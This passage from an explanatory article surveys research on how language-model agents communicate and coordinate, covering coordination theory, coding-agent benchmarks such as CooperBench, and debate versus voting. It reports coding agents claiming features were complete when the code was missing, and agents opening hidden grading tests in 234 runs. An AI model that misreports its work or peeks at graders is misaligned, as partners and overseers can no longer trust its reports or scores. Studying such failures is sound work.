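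Davidson and colleagues then let o3 write only the opening message before a copy of GPT-4.1-mini took its place. This alone raised the score well above that of two GPT-4.1-mini agents. o3 had seen only half of the maze when it wrote the message, so it could not have revealed the route. Its message gave the weaker agents a way to refer to squares. o3 helped less the longer the weaker models had been talking before it joined.

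Eisenstein and colleagues, whose models often ended their conversations too soon, also looked for reasons in what the models wrote. One possible reason was that an agent gives in too easily to its partner. In a chess task, two agents each saw one position from the same match and had to decide together which came earlier. When one Gemini 2.5 agent proposed an answer early, the other accepted wrong answers far less often than right ones, so deference does not seem to explain the errors in this task.

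Most of the models failed to identify which information to send in this game. Captured pieces never return, so the board with more pieces is the earlier one, and each agent needs to send only a number or two. Of the five models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro counted the pieces. GPT-4o and two small open models listed what looked like random parts of the board and scored about 50%, the same as guessing.

People seem to be better than language models at this. An earlier study used the same pictures as one of Eisenstein and colleagues' games, and pairs of people picked the right picture 86–91% of the time, using only about 60 words between them. No model did as well, although the people had more pictures to choose from. The comparison is rough, because the people were speaking, had no limit on turns and always had a matching picture to find.

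### Which tasks can a team split?

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues worked out how the resources needed to process a long input split among agents depend on the task. In their model, w agents each receive an equal part of an input of length N, and one of them, the manager, gives the answer. Time is the length of the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. The table leaves out constant factors.

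| Task | Time | Messages | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one fact | 1 | 1 | w |
| Keep track of a changing state | N/w + log w | w | N |
| Follow a chain of k facts | k | k | at most w × k |

A team can finish sooner than a single agent, but it can't do much less total work, because one agent could carry out everyone's steps in turn. Suppose four agents must find out whether 11100100 contains an even number of 1s, and each gets two digits. Their counts are even, odd, odd and even. The first agent reports to the second, which combines the results and gets odd, while the third reports to the fourth, which also gets odd. The second then reports to the fourth, which gets even, because two odd numbers add up to an even one. With 1,024 digits and 32 agents, this method takes about 37 steps in a row instead of 1,024, but requires 31 messages.

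Agents get no such saving when they follow a chain of facts, because they have to find the links one at a time. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also proved that adding agents never saves time on a task while the number of messages stays fixed. If a fixed number of messages is enough for a team of any size, a single model can already solve the task in a fixed number of steps.

In the tests, which used Llama 3.3 70B, the agents were told exactly who should report to whom. On long strings of digits, reporting in pairs did better than a majority vote among agents that each read everything. Splitting the input also helped agents find one sentence in a long text. The vote became less accurate as the text grew, but the divided team did not. So a team can beat models that see the whole input if those models handle long inputs badly and someone has worked out the procedure. Liu and colleagues' agents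 had to work out their own procedure and get the full answer to every member instead of one manager.

The test results fit this theory fairly well, but they come from different models, so they only suggest which features matter. Agents succeed more often when each can summarize its part in a short report. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded on 62.0% of Liu and colleagues' simplest tasks, where an agent could send just its largest number, and on 11.7% of the hardest, where data had to pass between all the agents.

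Discussion also works better when agents have to combine only a few facts. In HiddenBench, every private fact is necessary, and GPT-4.1's gain from discussion fell from 35 points with three agents to 1 point with seven. If each private fact independently has a 70% chance of being mentioned, all three come up 34% of the time and all seven only 8% of the time. The exact trend is uncertain because each of the larger team sizes had only five tasks, and teams of six did better than teams of five.

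Agents do better when they can tell that something is missing. Hidden squares in a maze appear as question marks, and o3 asked about them. Agents in HiddenBench aren't shown that anything is missing. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents that they had different information, accuracy on the handwritten tasks rose from about 23% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%.

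Finally, it matters whether an agent can recognise a bad proposal from its own information. In task allocation, an agent with 6 units of time can reject a plan that needs 7 without knowing anything else. In the evacuation task, neither the leader who knows about the fire nor the one who knows where the truck was going has a reason to object to East Town.

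## Why do agents that have agreed on a plan still clash?

Agents that have shared their facts still need a plan, and even after agreeing on one, they may fail to carry it out together. An agent may doubt that its partner received the last message, or the partner may not do what it agreed to do. Theorists have studied the first problem since the 1970s and proved that messages over an unreliable channel can never fully remove the doubt. In 2026, several experiments found that pairs of coding agents often clash after seeming to agree, but few of these clashes resemble the ones in the theory.

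### The coordinated attack problem

Two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses the army. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger. *Common knowledge revisited* credits the problem to Jim Gray, who described it in 1978. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

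Suppose general A sends general B the message "attack at dawn" and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows, so B sends an acknowledgement. If that arrives too, A knows that B knows the plan, but B can't tell whether A knows this, so B needs an acknowledgement of the acknowledgement, and so on. Each delivery adds one more level of "A knows that B knows", but common knowledge requires infinitely many levels. However many messages get through, the sender of the latest one can't tell whether it arrived.

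A few levels might seem enough to act on. They are not enough if the generals insist on never attacking alone:

1. Suppose that some set of rules sometimes leads to a joint attack. Of all the cases where this happens, take one with the fewest delivered messages.
2. The general who sent the last delivered message never learned that it arrived, and so would have attacked even if it had not.
3. The rules never let one general attack alone, so the other general must also attack when that message goes missing.
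4. The generals then attack with one delivered message fewer, which contradicts the choice in step 1.

The argument fails only if the generals attack even when no messages are delivered. The problem rules this out by assuming that they start with no plan to attack.

Halpern and Moses, in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* (1990), explained the result in terms of common knowledge. They proved that whenever generals who follow correct rules attack, their attack is common knowledge. They also proved that if delivery is not guaranteed, messages can't create common knowledge that wouldn't have existed without them. Generals who follow correct rules therefore never attack.

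### The electronic mail game

These generals refuse to take any risk of attacking alone. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that even players who weigh this risk against the reward can fail to coordinate. The table lists one general's payoffs in a simplified version of the game.

| | Partner attacks | Partner holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a weak enemy | 10 | −20 |
| Attack a strong enemy | −20 | −20 |
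| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

Only Alice learns whether the enemy is weak. The enemy is strong with probability 0.51 and weak with probability 0.49, the probabilities in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. If the enemy is weak, Alice's computer automatically emails Bob's. Each computer then confirms every email it receives, including confirmations, until one gets lost. Suppose each email has a 1% chance of getting lost, and each general sees only how many emails their own computer has sent. They then reason as follows:

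1. If Alice's computer has sent nothing, the enemy is strong, so she holds back.
2. If Bob's computer has sent nothing, either the enemy is strong (probability 0.51) or Alice's email got lost (0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). The enemy is about 99% likely to be strong, so he holds back.
3. Suppose Alice's computer has sent one email and received no reply. Either her email got lost (0.01) or Bob's confirmation did (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). There is thus a 50.25% chance that Bob heard nothing and will hold back. Even if he would attack in the other case, attacking is worth only 0.4975 × 10 − 0.5025 × 20 ≈ −5.1 to Alice. She holds back, although she knows the enemy is weak.
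4. If Bob's computer has sent one email, it is slightly more likely that this email got lost than that Alice's next one did. If it got lost, Alice is in the position described in step 3 and holds back. So Bob holds back as well.

The same reasoning applies after any number of emails. When the enemy is weak, an average of 99 emails arrive before one gets lost, and the generals still act as if none had arrived. The result also holds with more realistic message timing and with more than two players, according to *Faulty Communication*.

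### Accepting a small risk

In this game, the generals would do better without confirmations. Suppose Alice's computer sends a single email and Bob's never replies. Alice attacks whenever the enemy is weak, and Bob attacks if he gets the email. When the enemy is weak, they attack together 99% of the time, so Alice's expected payoff is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7. Bob runs no risk, because he attacks only when he knows that Alice will. With confirmations, if Alice gets no reply, she thinks it slightly more likely than not that Bob never got her email.

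The game also assumes that a general who holds back loses nothing when the other attacks alone, but teammates with a shared reward would both lose. Suppose both lose 20 whenever exactly one attacks, and Bob attacks if he has received at least one email. If Alice gets no confirmation, she expects to lose about 5.1 by attacking and about 10 by holding back, so she attacks. The team's average reward is then 9.7 when the enemy is weak, with or without confirmations.

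The team must settle on this rule beforehand, because "never attack" is also stable. A general whose partner never attacks would only do harm by attacking. If even a 1% risk is too high, Alice can send three copies of her email, which reduces the chance that Bob gets none to one in a million if losses are independent.

*A computer scientist looks at game theory* states that no mechanism can guarantee a coordinated attack. But generals who can tolerate occasional failure may need only one message.

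### What teammates owe each other

Circumstances may change while a team is carrying out its plan. Joint intentions theory, which Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque developed around 1990, describes what team members must then tell each other. A team is jointly committed to a goal if all its members want to achieve it and this is common knowledge. They stay committed until it is common knowledge that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant.

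Someone working alone can drop a goal after learning one of these things. A team member who learns it privately can also stop pursuing the goal, but must then try to make the discovery common knowledge. Suppose one coding agent has promised to write a function that its partner's code will call. If the agent finds that the function can't work, it must tell its partner, who would otherwise keep relying on the function.

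Over an unreliable channel, the team member can't fully succeed, for the same reason that the generals can't. The theory requires only that it try. Even trying can do more harm than good, as in the helicopter test, where always reporting did badly when the partner could see the news for itself.

The duty to report also depends on what the agent believes. An agent that wrongly thinks it has written the function will report success in good faith. This meets the theory's requirement, but the agent's partner is still relying on a function that doesn't exist.

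### Two coding agents and one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well coding agents divide overlapping work. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source software libraries. Each task gives two agents the same starting code and asks each to add a different feature. The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines, and the researchers checked that the features are compatible. But in 77% of the tasks, combining the reference solutions directly causes a conflict.

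Each agent sees only its own feature's description and edits its own copy of the code. It can message its partner at any time, and the message appears in the partner's next prompt. When both have finished, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The team succeeds only if all the tests pass.

The software first tries an ordinary merge, which fails if both agents have changed the same block of lines. If it fails, the software tries keeping both agents' versions of the conflicting lines. If conflicts remain, a small language model resolves them.

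The January 2026 version of the paper reports a success rate of about 25% for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs, roughly half that of one agent that implements both features. Its detailed results, shown in the table, are slightly higher. The table's last two columns count only successes from the ordinary merge.

| Model | One agent | Silent pair | Talking pair | Silent, ordinary merge | Talking, ordinary merge |
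|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 27.9% | 27.9% | 13.9% | 20.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 27.3% | 25.9% | 12.3% | 16.7% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.9% | 14.0% | 8.6% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 14.7% | 13.3% | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 3.4% | 4.6% | 1.5% | 2.3% |

Talking made no significant difference to any model's final success rate. It reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models, and with an ordinary merge it raised GPT-5's success rate by 6.5 percentage points. But when the merge kept both versions of conflicting lines, success rates rose to 26.7% for GPT-5 pairs that didn't talk and 26.6% for pairs that did, because the messages had mostly prevented conflicts that a mechanical rule could resolve.

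Sending messages took up to 20% of the agents' actions, split about equally between plans, questions and updates.

In one task from the template library Jinja, two agents each had to add an option to a function that groups items. One option made the function treat "CA" and "ca" as different groups, and it was supposed to be off by default. The agents exchanged ten messages totaling over 3,000 words, almost all about which lines each would edit. The first agent mentioned the correct default. The second later reported that it had added this option too, with the opposite default, and neither noticed the contradiction.

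Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents are good at agreeing on where to edit but neglect what the code should do. Their prompt probably encouraged this, because it required agents to prevent merge conflicts, share exact line ranges early and coordinate line by line, but not to compare default values or check that their designs were compatible. A different prompt might produce more useful conversations, although the researchers report only marginal gains from improving the wording.

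### How agreements broke down

To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause.

**Wrong expectations (42%).** One agent clearly explains what it is doing, but the other acts as if that work did not exist. In one run, the first agent said it was rewriting part of a file and that its new code would call its partner's function. The partner said where it would insert the code that this function needed. The first agent still went ahead as if that code would not be there, and the merged program failed.

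Sometimes an agent even ignores a direct warning. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reprints an exchange in which one agent warned its partner that adding both a section header and the first agent's data type would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including both. Its version of the data type was wrong and replaced the correct one in the merged code.

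**Broken commitments (32%)** occur when an agent does not do what it promised. One agent said it would add a check that "happens FIRST in get()", and gave the line numbers. It later announced that the implementation was complete and ticked off the feature, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner could not see the first agent's copy of the code, so it could not discover this in time.

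**Poor communication (26%).** An agent does not give its partner the information or decision the partner needs. In one case, an agent asked, "Which approach would you prefer?" and explained that it wanted to avoid losing any functionality. Its partner never answered, and both carried on with their own assumptions.

These shares are rough because they correspond to only 21, 16 and 13 runs. The true share of wrong expectations could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 56%, and that of poor communication from 16% to 40%. The categories also overlap, since an agent that ignores a warning has arguably failed both to communicate and to form the right expectation.

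Khatua and colleagues also had GPT-5 label the visible symptoms in all the failed runs. Its labels matched those of human experts in 48 of 50 cases. The most common symptoms were duplicated work (33.2%) and incompatible designs (29.7%). Broken commitments and claims that the partner couldn't check together made up only 8.0%. This is consistent with the 32% above, since a broken promise can show up as an incompatible design, but it means the 32% depends on how the researchers interpreted a few runs.

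Some pairs did coordinate well. In one successful run, an agent offered its partner a choice of two complete ways to divide the work, including who would add a shared import and who would edit a shared file. The partner picked the first. Such exchanges were rare, but they left much less room for misunderstanding than a general promise to avoid conflicts.

### Are the tasks simply too hard?

A single GPT-5 agent completed 48% of the tasks and a pair only 28%, so coding ability alone can't explain the results. But the single agent's job is easier in one respect, because it never has to merge two separately edited copies. Perhaps nobody could do well when they have to merge copies this way.

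Khatua and colleagues tested this possibility with human developers in a later version of the study, presented at the COLM conference in October 2026. They report that human pairs solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten. So pairs can solve most of the tasks even when they work in separate copies.

The later version also gives separate results for tasks where each agent can implement its own feature alone. The best models still failed about half of these when working in pairs. Some of those failures may be ordinary coding mistakes, because an agent that has solved a problem once may fail on the next attempt. If each agent succeeded 75% of the time, both would succeed only 56% of the time even if they never clashed. The human result is stronger evidence that coordination is the problem.

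In a small test on 46 tasks, success fell as teams grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is inevitable if each new agent adds a feature that must work. If each feature had the same independent chance of success as in the pairs, the rates would be about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The steeper actual drop suggests that extra agents also caused more clashes.

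The models in the January study date from 2025, but newer ones have similar problems. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao et al., November 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and three open models on 155 tasks. In these tasks, the agents work for different developers and may not know about each other. For example, one developer wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, while another wants the option of descending order. Both agents replace the same line of code, and a naive merge satisfies at most one of the developers.

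On tasks with this kind of direct conflict, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 62% of the time when one agent had both requests, but only 16% when two agents worked in parallel without knowing about each other. On tasks where the agents had to agree on a shared interface, the rates were 86% and 57%. Agents that didn't communicate scored low on the conflict tasks partly because Mediratta and colleagues kept only tasks where correct separate solutions fail when combined. Exchanging messages could have prevented these failures, but it recovered only a small part of the loss. Telling an agent that it had a peer did not help significantly either.

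The agents usually wrote about the right things, such as the code they shared. But they often read messages too late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then did not follow it.

### How messages grow with team size

If every member of a team writes to every other, the number of messages grows roughly with the square of the team's size. A message can go in two directions in a pair and 56 in a team of eight. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, measured the actual growth in 1,902 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one task, each agent held part of a program's specification. In another, each wrote one or more consecutive steps of a calculation.

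On the first task, the average number of messages rose from 6.1 with two agents to 28.5 with four and 71.3 with eight. On the second, the number of messages grew almost with the square of team size (an exponent of 1.92). However, much of this growth came from agents contacting each other for the first time. On the first task, the number of messages per possible sender-receiver pair fell from about 3 with two agents to 1.27 with eight.

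The number of messages also stopped growing in the largest teams. On a calculation with sixteen steps, teams of four sent 21.4 messages on average, teams of eight sent 47.0 and teams of sixteen sent 46.8. The largest teams mostly addressed everyone at once instead of writing to individuals. These totals may not carry over to other tasks. Even on the first task, two batches of runs with identical prompts gave growth exponents of 1.76 and 2.44.

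Sending more messages did not ensure agreement. In one test, teams had to produce invoices in eight steps. The instructions for step seven said to pass on the tax unrounded, and those for step eight said to round everything once at the end. Teams of two or four succeeded in nine runs out of ten because one agent handled both steps. Teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed all ten runs. Destefanis and Aste found that these larger teams discussed rounding in every run without settling it, and sent more messages than the teams of four.

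In 234 of the 1,902 runs, the agents opened the hidden tests that would grade their work. This may have inflated some success rates, but it can't explain why the teams of eight failed.

### Is common knowledge the missing ingredient?

The generals in the theory know the plan and want to carry it out, but they hold back because neither can be sure enough that the other will act. The coding agents tended to make the opposite mistake of being too confident that their work would fit together. In one CooperBench run, the agents agreed that one would add code to correct an image's orientation and the other would crop the image afterwards. Both said they expected no conflicts. Their changes merged without conflicts, but the code for correcting the orientation was missing.

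Most of the failures also happened long before the generals' problem could arise, since that problem begins only once a true message has arrived and the receiver is ready to act on it. When an agent wrongly claims to have added a check, nobody can know that the check is there, because it doesn't exist. When an agent ignores a warning, the message has arrived but hasn't changed what the agent does. When a question goes unanswered, there is no agreed plan to become common knowledge.

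Lost messages can't explain the CooperBench results, because the software put every message into the partner's next prompt. Mediratta and colleagues' agents were in a position closer to that of the generals, since a sender could not count on its partner reading a message in time. But an unread message is a much simpler problem than an endless chain of acknowledgements, because the partner only needs to read the message once to get the information it lacks.

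*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) shows how much a single good message can help when changes merge cleanly but do not work together. Suppose one agent makes a shop's software keep copies of prices for faster lookup, and another adds a way to update many prices in the main database at once. Each change works alone, but together they leave customers seeing old prices because the bulk update does not refresh the copies.

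The main test used 36 tasks built around real functions from the web framework Django. In each task, a script changed how a function worked while GPT-5.5 wrote code that used it. When GPT-5.5 received no message about the change, the two pieces of code clashed in 105 of 108 runs. When it received a short description of the change, 89 of 108 runs avoided the clash. Common knowledge was unnecessary, because the script's change was already set and GPT-5.5 sent no acknowledgement.

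That message was better than most that agents send each other, because software wrote it from the finished change, which made it accurate and complete. Agents that are still working can describe only their plans or partial results. The tasks were also designed to produce clashes. When Xia and colleagues tested agents on 417 pairs of real changes to Django, they found a clash in only one of 834 runs, perhaps because developers had already made those changes compatible during review.

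The theory may still matter at the end of a job, because an agent that has finished can't adapt to changes its partner makes afterwards. A late change to a shared design therefore always carries some risk. But wrong expectations, broken promises and unanswered questions account for all 50 failures that Khatua and colleagues read, and acknowledgements alone would not have prevented many of them. An acknowledgement could have confirmed that the partner had read the promise to add a check, but the partner would still have had to look at the code to find that the check was missing.

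## What does talking add when agents already share their information?

When every agent on a team has the same question and the same evidence, nobody has a private fact to report. In theory, talking then adds nothing for ideal agents who already have a joint policy. Real agents make mistakes, so talking may still help them correct their reasoning or divide up the work. But it also takes effort, and it can make agents think alike when the team needs independent attempts. Teams with fully shared information serve as a control, because any effect of talking must come from something other than the exchange of private facts. Wang and colleagues used this control and found that discussion corrected planning mistakes even among fully informed agents.

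Most of the experiments use debate, in which each agent answers alone, reads the others' answers and reasoning, and then answers again, often for several rounds. The majority answer usually becomes the team's answer. The silent baseline is a majority vote among agents that never read each other's answers. Debate takes more computation than a single vote, so a fair test allows the baseline the same amount, for example by having it produce more answers.

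### Why a summary cannot beat its source

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that a single agent should do at least as well as a team with the same budget for thinking. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that team members write from C. The data processing inequality states that

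I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary of a report can leave out the answer, but it can't reveal more about the answer than the report does. Anyone who has C could also write the same messages and then decide as the team would. The lowest possible error rate with C is therefore no higher than with M.

This argument assumes an agent that makes perfect use of C. A model's own notes also come from C, so by the same inequality they can't add information about the answer, yet models answer better after writing them. In Tran and Kiela's tests, a single agent's average accuracy increased from 29.0% to 42.7% when its limit rose from 100 to 5,000 thinking tokens. So the inequality doesn't show which arrangement reasons better in practice. Tran and Kiela predict that teams will catch up when a single agent makes poor use of the information it has.

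### Equal budgets for thinking

The experiments used Qwen3-30B, a 70B DeepSeek-R1 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two sets of questions that require several linked facts. Each team divided one allowance of thinking tokens among its members. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, and each worker passed its result to the next. In the debate, two agents answered the question and criticised each other's answers, and a judge picked one. A silent team produced several independent answers for a judge to choose from. The table shows average accuracy.

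| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Sequential team | Debate | Silent team with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With an allowance of 1,000 tokens or more, no team had a higher average than the single agent. The allowance was a maximum, and single agents often used far fewer tokens. On the harder question set, with 10,000 tokens allowed, a single Qwen3-30B agent used 1,462 tokens and got 27.1% right. A debating team of Qwen3-30B agents used 4,465 and got 24.4%.

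Teams beat the single agent in a few conditions, including the 100-token limit, which left hardly any room to reason. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% on the harder questions, while the single agent scored 41.9%. Asking the single agent to weigh several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%. Much of debate's lead may therefore have come from getting Gemini to reason more.

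The sequential team also beat the single agent when Tran and Kiela masked or replaced about 70% of Qwen3-30B's written reasoning before the model gave its answer. With milder damage, the single agent still did better. This fits their prediction, but they damaged only the model's own reasoning, so the test does not show that teams cope better with long or confusing documents.

The two arrangements sometimes failed on different questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the single agent was right on 124 of 1,175 questions, and only the sequential team was right on 72. Choosing the correct answer whenever either arrangement produced one would have raised accuracy from 33% to 39%.

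### Why debate may lead nowhere on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation for why debate often adds little. In its model, an agent keeps a score for each possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its score. After every round, the agent adds one point to an answer's score for each agent that gave that answer, including itself.

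Suppose five agents each start with 3 points for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. On average, three of their five answers will be right, so after one round an agent's expected scores are 6 and 4, and its expected probability of being right is still 0.6. This makes the probability a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value. A particular debate can move the agents towards the truth or away from it, but debate doesn't change their average probability of being right.

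The theorem assumes that each agent listens to others who, on average, believe in the right answer as strongly as it does. The model also assumes that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. If agents can tell good arguments from bad ones, this assumption fails and debate can help.

The theorem is about each agent's own belief, and the team's vote can get worse even if no agent's belief does. In the example, a vote among the five agents is right 68.3% of the time before they talk and 66.7% of the time after one round. Agents who have read the same answers are more likely to make the same mistake, so combining their votes corrects fewer errors.

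Choi and colleagues also ran debates among five copies of a model on seven sets of questions.

| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Most of Qwen's loss came from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six sets, both methods scored about 73%. Choi and colleagues then tried an artificial rule under which an agent that reached the right answer never changed it. Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 82.9%, which indicates how much debate could gain if agents kept correct answers. A rule that real agents could follow, keeping any answer that matched the majority's, scored about 76%, no better than voting straight away.

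A larger test was slightly more favorable to debate. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared three agents debating for three rounds with a vote among nine independent answers from the same model. Across 23 open models and four tasks, one agent averaged 80.4%, debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%, so debate beat a single agent but voting worked just as well. Debate also processed 3.4 times as many tokens, because agents reread each other's work, and nearly all of its benefit came from the first exchange. Debate had looked 1.8 points worse than voting until Ferreira and colleagues corrected for transcripts that exceeded the models' input limits, a problem that may also explain some earlier reports of harm.

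### Giving up correct answers

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested ten teams of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For each team, on each of three sets of questions, they compared a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons and rose in nine. The worst case was a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents, whose score on general-knowledge questions fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. A team with one agent of each kind rose from 57.8% to 63.4% on the same questions.

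Wynn and colleagues stress that debate can do harm even when strong agents outnumber weak ones. In the clearest case, a team of two Llama agents and one weaker Mistral agent lost between 6.8 and 8.2 points on each of the three sets. Stronger models held up better. When two GPT-4o-mini agents debated with one weaker agent, the changes ranged from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 1.0, small enough to be due to chance.

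Agents went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and they were most likely to give up a correct answer when no other agent shared it. This looks like conformity, but an agent that is usually right also has more correct answers to lose. If an agent starts with 80 right answers out of 100, then gives up 10% of those and corrects 25% of its 20 mistakes, it loses eight right answers and gains five. It ends up worse off even though it was more likely to correct a mistake than to give up a right answer.

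Agents also change their minds when nobody is talking to them. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separates this effect from the effect of talking by having some agents reconsider their answers alone. It reports that on 4,900 questions, majority-vote accuracy rose from 76.22% to 77.35% both when agents reconsidered alone and when they read each other's reasoning, which took 57% more tokens. On questions where the agents had disagreed, individual accuracy was 45.9% after they read the others' reasoning, compared with 42.2% after they reconsidered alone. This did not make the majority vote more accurate, perhaps because the agents had also become more alike.

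Wynn and colleagues promised agents a reward for each correct answer, but the agents gave up correct answers about as often as before, or more often.

### When debate beats a vote

*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates debate's effect into gains and losses. Debate helps when it recovers a right answer that only a minority gave, or finds one that nobody gave at first. It hurts when it overturns a majority that was right. Suppose the majority vote is right on 80 of 100 questions, and a minority has the right answer on another ten. If debate recovers five of those ten but overturns five of the 80, it gains nothing overall.

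Debate can therefore help only if the agents' first answers leave room for improvement and the agents can recognise a right answer. Zhao and colleagues found that debate helped Qwen3-4B but not the older Qwen2.5-3B. Across eight sets of questions, four debating Qwen3-4B agents averaged 74.8%, compared with 71.6% for a vote among 20 independent answers. Most of this gap came from one set of 60 moral questions, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Across the other seven sets, debate led by less than a point.

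Whether debate helps also depends on the level of confidence in the first answer. In *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), agents debated how the statements in an argument relate to each other. Debating every case improved 249 answers and made 236 worse. Most changes were improvements when the first answer was uncertain, but 62% were for the worse when confidence in it was high.

The strongest evidence for debate comes from models that make different mistakes. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had pairs of models look for errors in GPT-4's work, and scored them out of 100 with a measure that mainly rewards finding the errors. GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 alone and Llama 3.1 70B scored 77.3. Together they scored 83.5 when told to supply missing evidence and accept each other's good points, which also beat a vote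 among a larger number of answers from the same two models. The pair scored 82.1 when told to seek agreement and only 62.1 when told to argue for opposite sides. GPT-4o-mini did worse with a weaker partner, Mistral Small, than it did alone, scoring 79.4.

More capable models have less to gain from working together. *PACE* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues tested 260 arrangements of agents with tools and found that teams helped less as the single agent improved, and did worse than the single agent once it scored above about 45%. Tran and Kiela's results only partly fit this pattern. Debate helped Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions where it scored about 42% alone, but not on those where it scored 70%. However, debate also failed to help Qwen3-30B, which scored only 27%.

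### Crowding onto the same paths

Agents that start with the same information can learn different things if each runs its own tests. Talking then lets them divide a search, provided they don't all test the same things. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of 40 agents looking for a hidden combination, such as the settings that make a program fail. A candidate is a list of guesses about part of the combination. In each round, an agent tests a candidate, receives test results from d other agents, discards the candidates that these results rule out, and extends each remaining candidate in b ways by adding a guess.

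The critical degree of communication is the value of d above which wrong candidates die out faster than they multiply. Let q be the chance that one partner's result rules out a given wrong candidate. Each round then multiplies the number of wrong candidates by about

b(1 − q)^d.

If b is 2 and q is ⅛, the number grows by about 3% per round with five partners and shrinks by about 10% with six, so the critical degree is just above five.

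How much communication helps depends on how widely agents can reuse a result. A wrong password rules out only itself, so sharing it only saves other agents from trying it again. If each test reveals what to test next, extra agents can't speed up the search. Communication helps most when the same guess appears in many candidates, because one result can then eliminate them all. For such tasks, q grows as the candidates get longer, and the critical degree is roughly 2L·ln b / T, where L is the number of possible guesses and T is the number in the hidden combination. In the program-settings task, L was 46, T was 6 and b was 2, which gives 10.6, close to the 10.9 that Zheng and colleagues report.

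To measure the critical degree, they ran each team with 0, 8, 16, 24 and 39 partners per agent, counted the wrong candidates, and estimated where that count went from growing to shrinking. The estimates are rough because the gaps between these settings are wide. Simple rule-based agents matched the theory closely on three tasks. Language models came fairly close on some tasks when software reported every result for them, but most needed more partners when they chose what to report. For Qwen3.5-9B, that change raised the critical degree in the program-settings task from 12.9 to 29.2. Across the tasks, the model shared only about 36% of its negative results, which let partners discard candidates, while GPT-6 luna shared 84%.

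More reasoning made the agents' search less varied. As GPT-6 luna's reasoning effort rose, the average number of different guesses its agents tested fell from 25.5 to 11.3 in the program-settings task, and from 14.2 to 8.8 in a task about discovering a physical law. Zheng and colleagues found that the agents concentrated on the most informative paths. Each agent's choice was sensible on its own, but the agents learned less from each other because they were running the same tests. The critical degree rose in most cases. With more reasoning, individual agents were still at least as likely to finish the search, and often more likely in the physics task.

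## What makes dialogue more useful?

Many failures in these experiments had little to do with how well agents wrote. One coding agent could not see that its partner had broken a promise, robots duplicated each other's work, and teams argued about a rounding rule that no agent was responsible for. Developers have tried shared code, lead agents, turn-taking, task lists and training. The most successful remedies for coding agents let them work from each other's actual code, which often leaves them less to discuss. When the messages themselves are the problem, asking first and correcting stated probabilities can help.

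### Sharing code as well as messages

An agent that can read its partner's code does not have to trust a promise about it. In May 2026, CooperBench's developers tested this with GPT-5.5 on 50 pairs of features. CooperBench's *team harness ablation report* compares a single agent with three kinds of pair:

- **Messages only:** the agents can write to each other but work on separate copies of the code.
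- **Shared repository:** they can also fetch and merge each other's code.
- **Team:** they have a lead agent, a list of tasks to claim, and a shared folder for notes and code.

| Arrangement | Pairs of features completed, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Messages only | 13 |
| Team without the shared folder | 15 |
| Team without the task list | 20 |
| One agent | 24 |
| Shared repository | 28 |
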